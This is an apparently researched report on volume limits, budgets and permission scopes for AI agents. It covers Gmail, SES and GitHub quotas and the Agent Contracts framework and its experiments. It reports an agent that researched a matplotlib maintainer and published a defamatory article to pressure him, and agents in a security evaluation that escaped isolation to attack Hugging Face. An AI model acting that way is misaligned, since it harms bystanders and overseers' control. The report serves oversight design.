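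Customers on a free trial can send 500 messages a day. Their limit rises only after they have paid at least $100, and the increase can take up to 75 days after that. An agent with ten trial accounts could send 5,000 messages a day, but would have to pay and wait to send many more. Personal accounts are also limited to 500 messages a day, and Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails* says that users who reach the limit can usually send again within 1 to 24 hours.

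Gmail's API also limits each user of a program to 6,000 "quota units" a minute, which Google says represent "Gmail resource usage". According to Nylas, a company that sells email software, sending a message uses 100 units and reading one uses 20. An agent could therefore send 60 messages a minute and would reach the Workspace limit of 2,000 after about 33 minutes. It could read 300 messages a minute, so copying the 40,000-message mailbox from the previous section would take about two and a quarter hours.

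These units track the load on Google's servers. A message to 500 people uses 100 units, the same as a message to one person, because Google counts units per request. Google also plans to bill for API use above a daily threshold, with 90 days' notice. Nylas puts the threshold at 80 million units per project, which is enough to read four million messages. Copying the 40,000-message mailbox would use 1% of that.

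### Amazon's email quota

Amazon Simple Email Service (SES) sends emails such as receipts and password resets for companies' software. According to AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES*, a new account can send to 200 recipients a day, so one message to 50 people uses a quarter of the quota. The quota applies separately in each AWS region.

New Amazon SES accounts start in a restricted trial status that Amazon calls a sandbox. AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)* explains that these accounts can send at most one message a second, and only to a test mailbox or to addresses and domains that the customer has verified. The rule on verified addresses is a permission scope, and it protects strangers better than the quota does, because an agent that opened a new account could not write to them at all.

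When an account reaches its sending quota, Amazon drops the message and returns an error. Amazon doesn't retry, according to AWS's *Errors related to the sending quotas for your Amazon SES account*, so a harness that ignores the error loses the message. Outside the sandbox, the quota varies by account. AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas* describes automatic increases for customers who send high-quality mail. As with server quotas, an agent that sends such mail for a while may gain a higher limit without anyone at its company requesting one.

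### GitHub's limit on new content

GitHub counts requests that create content. *GitHub API Rate Limit Guide* gives creating issues, posting comments and modifying pull requests as examples. (An issue is a public report of a problem or a task, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.) GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* says that actions on the website and through the APIs count toward the same limit, so an agent can't get a second allowance by switching to a browser. Some kinds of content have lower limits.

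GitHub's limit of 500 comments an hour would let an agent post 12,000 a day, far more than a project's volunteers could read. But GitHub sets such limits to prevent abuse and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a site with traffic, and 500 an hour suits that purpose.

### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he declined its code. Matplotlib is a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) writes that a surge of poor contributions from coding agents had led the project to require a human who could show that they understood each change.

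The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software with which people run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. The incident went like this:

1. The agent opened a pull request with a small speed improvement. Shambaugh had written up the task himself and set it aside for beginners.
2. Shambaugh closed the request under the project's policy.
3. The agent researched his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It then published an article of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact.
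4. The agent replied to the closed request with a link to the article, as Willison (2026) also reported at the time.
5. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, one of which was "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised and went on submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, regardless of who wrote it.

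Outsiders can't be sure how much the agent did on its own. It was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running without a person at that point. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder, the operator claims not to have commissioned the article or read it before it appeared, but there is only the operator's word for this. According to Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article.

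Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply to the article. From the comments he happened to see online, he informally estimated that about a quarter sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh pointed out that this added a second set of false statements about him to the public record.

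### One post out of 500

GitHub's limit would have counted the article as one post, if it covered publishing to a website hosted on GitHub. The comment with the link would have brought the total to two, out of the 500 allowed that hour. Over the 59 hours, the limit would have allowed 29,500 posts. The email limits would have counted nothing, since none of the accounts of the incident mentions the agent sending email.

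A spending cap would have been no more useful. An article of 1,100 words is roughly 1,500 tokens, which cost three cents at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. The research would have cost more, but probably no more than ordinary work on a pull request. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so each provider counted only part of the agent's use. The attribution problem arose here too, because nobody could connect the GitHub account to a person until the operator wrote in.

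A limit on the number of posts would have stopped the article only if the operator had set it to zero, which is the same as a permission scope that forbids posting. The operator could also have required approval for each post, which might have worked, but only if the operator had read the article before approving it.

### What volume limits are good for

Volume limits work regardless of what the agent is trying to do. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent with a Workspace account and uses it to send a fraudulent message that fools one recipient in 1,000. An attacker with a million addresses and no limit could expect 1,000 victims. A limit of 2,000 unique outside recipients a day would reduce that to two a day, or six in total if the company takes three days to notice.

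If N is the number of recipients and h is the average harm per recipient, the total harm is N × h. A sending limit caps N, and the provider can enforce it by keeping a count and comparing it with the limit. Nobody has to read the messages or judge the agent's intentions, so clever wording doesn't get an attacker past the limit.

Reaching a limit can also prompt a person to check the activity. SJU's guide for its users, *Gmail sending limits in Google Workspace*, says the limit keeps compromised accounts from spreading spam or malware. When Google suspends a user for sending too much, the university's administrators receive an alert and contact the user to check whether the activity was genuine. The same alert would work if an agent were sending the email.

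A sending limit doesn't control h, the harm per message. In the fraud example, each message does little harm on average, so capping the number of messages caps most of the damage. In Shambaugh's case, N was one and nearly all the harm came from what the article said and who repeated it, so a lower limit wouldn't have helped. If Google cut the daily limit from 2,000 messages to 20, a shop's agent could no longer send its delivery notices, but an agent could still send a single damaging message.

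The usefulness of these limits therefore depends on which kind of harm is more common. They suit spam and mass fraud, where an attacker must send many messages because most people ignore them. They do little against an agent that researches one person before targeting them. Shambaugh fears a combination of the two, in which one person runs a hundred agents that each research and attack different people. Limits per account would do little to slow this. A hundred agents with a GitHub account each could create 50,000 pieces of content an hour, and they would need only a few hundred to attack a few hundred people.

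### Using what belongs to someone else

The agent also used the time of matplotlib's volunteers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task and measuring the possible gain than the change would have taken him, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from making it. The operator's meters counted none of that time. If an agent opens 20 pull requests a day and each takes a volunteer 15 minutes to review, it uses five hours of other people's work a day, and its operator pays only for the tokens.

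Agent platforms also don't count the use of other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

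Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. A token or dollar budget for the agents involved would have counted their model calls but not their use of Hugging Face's machines, because Hugging Face pays for those.

Suppose an agent with a $5 budget runs a job for 100 hours on another company's server without permission, and the server costs 50 cents an hour. The server's owner pays $50, while the agent's budget covers only the tokens used to start the job and check the result, perhaps a few cents. If the agent had rented the same server through its operator's cloud account, the $50 would at least have appeared on the operator's bill. The unauthorized job therefore looks cheaper in the operator's records than the rented one.

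The owner's meters may still record the use, as Google's billing did with the stolen Gemini key. But any limit the owner sets protects only the owner, and the owner's records attribute the use to the owner's account until somebody investigates. If an agent used ten companies' systems, each company would record a small amount of use, and none of it would count toward the agent's own budget.

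## Agent Contracts, a formal budget for several resources at once

An agent may run under a token budget, a dollar cap, a permission list and a time limit at once, and a different company or program may apply each one. In *Agent Contracts* (January 2026), independent researchers Qing Ye and Jing Tan proposed putting all of these into one formal contract that software outside the model enforces. They tested the proposal in four small experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

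*Agent Contracts* begins with a news story about a team that ran four research agents. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The bill was $47,000, or about $178 an hour. Better-documented losses are much smaller. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from public reports on GitHub, and the most expensive cost one user about $2,150.

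### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The last column of the table gives a value for each term in their example of an agent that reviews a proposed code change. The tools, time limit and weights in that column are invented to complete the example.

| Part | What the developer sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives and how the harness checks it | The project's name and the number of the change, which must be above zero |
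| O, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of issues and a yes or no, with at least 80% of issues correctly identified |
| S, skills | Which tools and kinds of knowledge the agent may use | Reading code and running tests, but not making payments |
| R, resources | A cap on each resource | 100,000 tokens and 50 API calls |
| T, time | A start time and a duration | 30 minutes from activation |
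| Φ, success criteria | Conditions with weights, and a pass mark | Review complete (0.5), issues correct (0.3), form correct (0.2), with a pass mark of 0.7 |
| Ψ, termination | Events that end the run whether or not it has succeeded | A cap reached, time up, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

S is a permission scope, and R and T are caps.

The success criteria are harder to apply than the caps. The harness adds the weights of the conditions that hold and compares the sum with the pass mark. In the example, a complete review in the correct form scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and passes, even if it misses most of the issues. A developer who wants accuracy to be essential has to set the weights so that a review can't pass without it. Measuring accuracy also takes a known answer, a person or another model, whereas the harness can read a token count from the provider's reply.

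A contract starts as a draft, becomes active and ends in one of four states. It is fulfilled if the agent meets the success criteria, violated if a resource reaches its cap, expired if time runs out, and terminated if somebody cancels it.

### Six resources, any of which can end the run

Ye and Tan list six common resources:

- tokens, with an example cap of 100,000
- API calls, with an example cap of 50
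- iterations, or rounds of the agent's work, with an example cap of 10
- web searches, counted in queries
- computing time, in seconds
- outside cost, with an example cap of $5

Let cᵢ be the amount of resource i that the agent has used and bᵢ its cap. The run ends as soon as cᵢ ≥ bᵢ for any resource. Suppose an agent under the example caps has used 60,000 tokens (60%), 20 API calls (40%), 9 iterations (90%) and $1 (20%). Ye and Tan summarise this by the highest percentage, here 90%. A harness could send a warning when that figure reaches, say, 80%. One more iteration ends the run, with up to 40,000 tokens and $4 unused.

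Separate caps can catch problems that a dollar budget misses, such as a loop of very cheap calls. But an agent can't use a surplus of one resource to cover a shortage of another, so one badly chosen cap can end a run that has plenty of everything else.

The definitions also conflict when usage exactly equals a cap. Ye and Tan consider an agent within budget while cᵢ ≤ bᵢ, but they also consider the contract violated once cᵢ ≥ bᵢ. An agent that succeeds on the last of its ten allowed iterations meets the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated", and whoever writes the harness has to decide which applies.

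Agent Contracts combines an advisory budget with an enforced one. For the advisory budget, a line in the prompt shows the model how much it has used and how much it may use. For the enforced budget, a monitor counts usage after each action and halts the agent at a cap. Ye and Tan acknowledge that one expensive call can still overshoot the cap, so they claim protection only across many calls. They rate time limits as fully enforceable, but the monitor checks the clock only before each action, so a command that runs for an hour can outlast a ten-minute contract.

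### Dividing a budget among helpers

An agent that manages others can write a smaller contract for each helper. Ye and Tan's conservation rule requires that the helpers' budgets add up to no more than the parent's, separately for each resource:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens and three helpers. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises, so the parent keeps 10,000 and divides the other 90,000. If it expects the helpers' tasks to require effort in a 3:2:1 ratio, they get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. When the first helper finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 return to the reserve, which now holds 30,000 for any agent that runs short.

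Under this rule, more helpers means less for each, and a helper that creates its own helpers has to divide its own share.

Ye and Tan state the rule in two ways. One version says that the helpers' total use can't exceed B, and the other says that their total allocation can't. The allocation version guarantees the other only if no helper passes its own cap. If helper j can overshoot by up to oⱼ, the correct bound is

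total use ≤ B + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ.

### Fifty research reports and one overspend

To test the rule, Ye and Tan had three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a writer, produce reports on 50 topics. The agents' budgets could total at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could run at most six web searches. The allocations never broke the rule in 50 trials. This is a weak test, because the software checks the rule by adding up the budgets before the agents start. The test could have revealed a bug in the software, but it provides no evidence about how agents behave.

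In one trial, an agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness halted it. Ye and Tan count this as enforcement working as designed, and the harness did stop a runaway agent, but only after it had exceeded its cap by 40%. If two other agents had caps totalling 60,000 and used all of it, the three would have used 116,000 tokens against combined caps of 100,000, although every allocation was correct. The formula for returning unused tokens would also give −16,000 for this agent. A reserve of 10,000 wouldn't cover that, so the parent would have to cut the budget of a helper that hadn't finished.

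A harness can avoid this by reserving the highest likely cost of a call before making it. Khan compared several ways of reserving it, using three helpers that each made one call at the same time. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, and the harness had estimated 31 beforehand.

| Arrangement | Total budget | Calls allowed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, updated only after each call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
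| Shared total, with 31 reserved before each call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Separate budgets of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate budgets of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the first arrangement, all three helpers checked the total before any had recorded its spending, so they all went ahead. Spending exceeded the cap in every one of the 30 trials. Reserving money first prevented this. Separate budgets, the arrangement that Ye and Tan's rule describes, also prevented it, but with a total of 60, each helper's share was too small for a single call. Khan set the model to give nearly identical replies, so the trials show how the overspending happens but don't estimate how often it would.

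### The code-review experiment

Ye and Tan's main result comes from a pair of agents that solve programming problems. One agent writes code, and the other tests it and either approves it or asks for changes. The pair attempted each of 70 problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty, once with a contract and once without.

| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | None | 50,000 |
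| Maximum iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Mean tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean iterations | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The contract reduced token use by 90%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). But it changed several things at once, halving the allowed iterations, limiting each run to six model calls, and adding messages about the remaining budget to the prompts.

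The token cap itself can't have stopped any of the contracted runs, as Ye and Tan's own figures show. They report a variance of 10.1 million for the contracted runs, which is a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. A single run at the 50,000 cap would have produced a variance of at least

(50,000 − 3,461)² / 69 ≈ 31.4 million

on its own. By the same reasoning, the longest contracted run used fewer than 30,000 tokens. The cap could have affected the result only through the figure that the models saw in their prompts.

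Calls fell by half and tokens per call fell by a factor of five, from about 3,800 to about 770, so the lower number of calls accounts for only part of the token saving. The iteration limit may also explain some of the drop in tokens per call, since later rounds carry a longer history and use more tokens. The messages about the budget may also have led the models to write less. Testing each change separately could show how much each one contributed.

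A token cap might still have helped the runs without a contract. Their token use had a standard deviation of about 73,000, more than twice the mean, so a few very long runs must have raised the average. At least one must have used more than 100,000 tokens within its six iterations, and a cap of 50,000 would have ended it early.

The 7.1-point loss in problems solved wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with 70 problems, the experiment can't distinguish a serious loss from none. The difference and p-value imply a standard error of about 4.7 points, and so a plausible range from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 2. The contract still looks efficient for anyone who can accept some failures, since the agents used about 58,000 tokens per solved problem without it and about 6,500 with it.

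Time limits did end runs in another experiment, in which Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three settings. The "urgent" setting allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and the model solved 70%. The "balanced" setting allowed 90 seconds and medium reasoning, and the model solved 86%. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality, but 26% of the urgent runs timed out, against 10% of the balanced ones. If timeouts count as failures, the model solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished under each setting, so the shorter deadline could explain nearly the whole difference.

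### Whether models keep to a budget they can see

Newer work suggests that prompt messages like Ye and Tan's can change a model's behaviour but can't replace an enforced cap. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) told models how many tool calls they could make. Most made fewer calls as the price per call rose, but they systematically exceeded the limit. When the prompt left the budget implicit, none of the models regulated its tool use. Ye and Tan cite an earlier finding that models often exceed tight token budgets. Their code-review experiment didn't test this, because its budget of 50,000 tokens was 14 times what the contracted agents used on average.

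Researchers also disagree about what a budget should count:

- *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) charges an agent only for the tokens it writes. Replies from its tools are free.
- *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) has one budget for output tokens and another for tool calls, and a tool call counts only if it succeeds.
- *BAGEN* (2026) counts input as well as output on every turn.

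Suppose that on each step an agent reads 10,000 tokens, writes 500 and makes a tool call that fails. A budget of 50,000 tokens lasts 100 steps under the first two rules, and the failed calls never reduce the tool budget. Under the third rule, the token budget runs out during the fifth step. So two results for "a 50,000-token budget" may describe very different amounts of work.

*BAGEN* also has agents predict, partway through a task, whether they can finish within the budget and how many more tokens they will need. If an agent correctly answers "impossible", an operator could raise the cap or cancel the task before the agent uses up the rest of the budget.

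### An outside test of the software

Khan tested Ye and Tan's Python package against his own budget tool. In one run of 30 trials, the wrapper for model calls raised an internal error every time, so Khan used the package's contract definitions and enforced the cap with separate code. In a later attempt, all 90 trials failed because the names of some settings had changed between versions. After Khan fixed the test and set a cap of two cents, Agent Contracts, his own tool and an ordinary Python counter all allowed one call, refused the next and stayed under the cap.

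This supports checking a contract before each call, but it also suggests that the formal framework adds little for one agent and one resource. For a single agent, four lines of Python did as well as Khan's tool. A contract is more useful when several agents share a budget that covers several resources, and Khan's comparison with the package didn't cover that case.

### Eight agent frameworks compared

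Ye and Tan also reviewed the documentation of eight frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK, Amazon Bedrock, LlamaIndex and smolagents.

| Feature | Built in | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum iterations | All eight | | |
| Timeout | All eight | | |
| Monitoring | All eight | | |
| Token limits | Seven | LangGraph | |
| Rate limits | LangGraph, CrewAI, Bedrock, smolagents | The other four | |
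| Guardrails (checks on content or actions) | OpenAI, Google, Bedrock | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex | AutoGen, smolagents |
| "Agent Contract" | | | All eight |

The result in the last row was nearly inevitable because the row is named after the proposal. Ye and Tan explain that none of the frameworks has cost budgets, deadlines, success criteria or a conservation rule for dividing a budget. But all eight have a timeout, which already limits how long an agent runs, and Ye and Tan treat a deadline as a start time plus a duration. The lack of dollar budgets, success criteria and a conservation rule is more meaningful.

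Khan's tests confirm three of the entries for maximum iterations, but the limits did not keep spending within the target. He ran a task that retries repeatedly, with a limit of 20 steps in LangGraph, 5 iterations in CrewAI and 4 turns in AutoGen. Each framework exceeded a spending target of two cents in 30 of 30 runs. In a similar test with a target of about half a cent, spending under such limits reached as much as 14 times the target. The frameworks counted steps correctly, but spending was hard to limit this way because the price of a step varied.

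The entry for Amazon Bedrock may be incomplete. Khan describes Bedrock budget actions that apply to a single session and cut off service when spending crosses a threshold. If that is right, at least one of the eight platforms has a cost budget, although it comes from the cloud provider's billing controls rather than the part of Bedrock that runs agents.

### What developers disclose about limits

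Finished products often publish less about their limits than frameworks do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. It relies on public documents and demonstrations, and on corrections from the developers.

Twelve of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring, or told users only when they had reached a rate limit. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) documented no way to stop an agent. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

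The Index's entry for Claude Code has fields for usage monitoring and emergency stops, but none for spending caps. The usage field records only that users can see how much context (the text the model is working from) the agent has used. Staufer and colleagues therefore can't say how many of the 30 agents have an enforced budget. They also didn't test the products, so some may have undocumented stop buttons.

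### What the contract doesn't count

Ye and Tan's six resources and their time limit cover some of the nine categories from the first section much better than others.

| Category | What a contract would count |
|---|---|
| Computing and tokens | Tokens, API calls, iterations and computing time |
| Time | The duration of the contract |
| Money | Outside cost, if the harness learns of it |
| Energy and materials | Only their price, as part of outside cost |
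| Standing access | Nothing |
| Information | The number of web searches, but not how much the agent reads or copies |
| Copies and helper agents | What helpers use, but not how many there are |
| Other people's resources | Nothing |
| Influence on people | Nothing directly, although each message might count as an API call |

The skill list does restrict access, since an agent without an email tool can't send email through the harness, but it keeps no count.

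A developer could add a resource to the list, such as "people contacted" with a cap of 200. The harness could keep that count if every message went through one email tool, but it would not count messages that the agent sent by running its own program in a shell. Similarly, the conservation rule covers only helpers that the parent creates under a contract, not agents started from the command line.

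Standing access is harder to add to a contract because, in Ye and Tan's model, the amount used can only go up. That suits tokens and money but not things an agent holds for a while and then gives back. If an agent opens ten accounts and closes nine, a contract would record ten, whereas a quota on open accounts would record one. When the contract ends, the harness releases the unspent budget, but the tenth account stays open.
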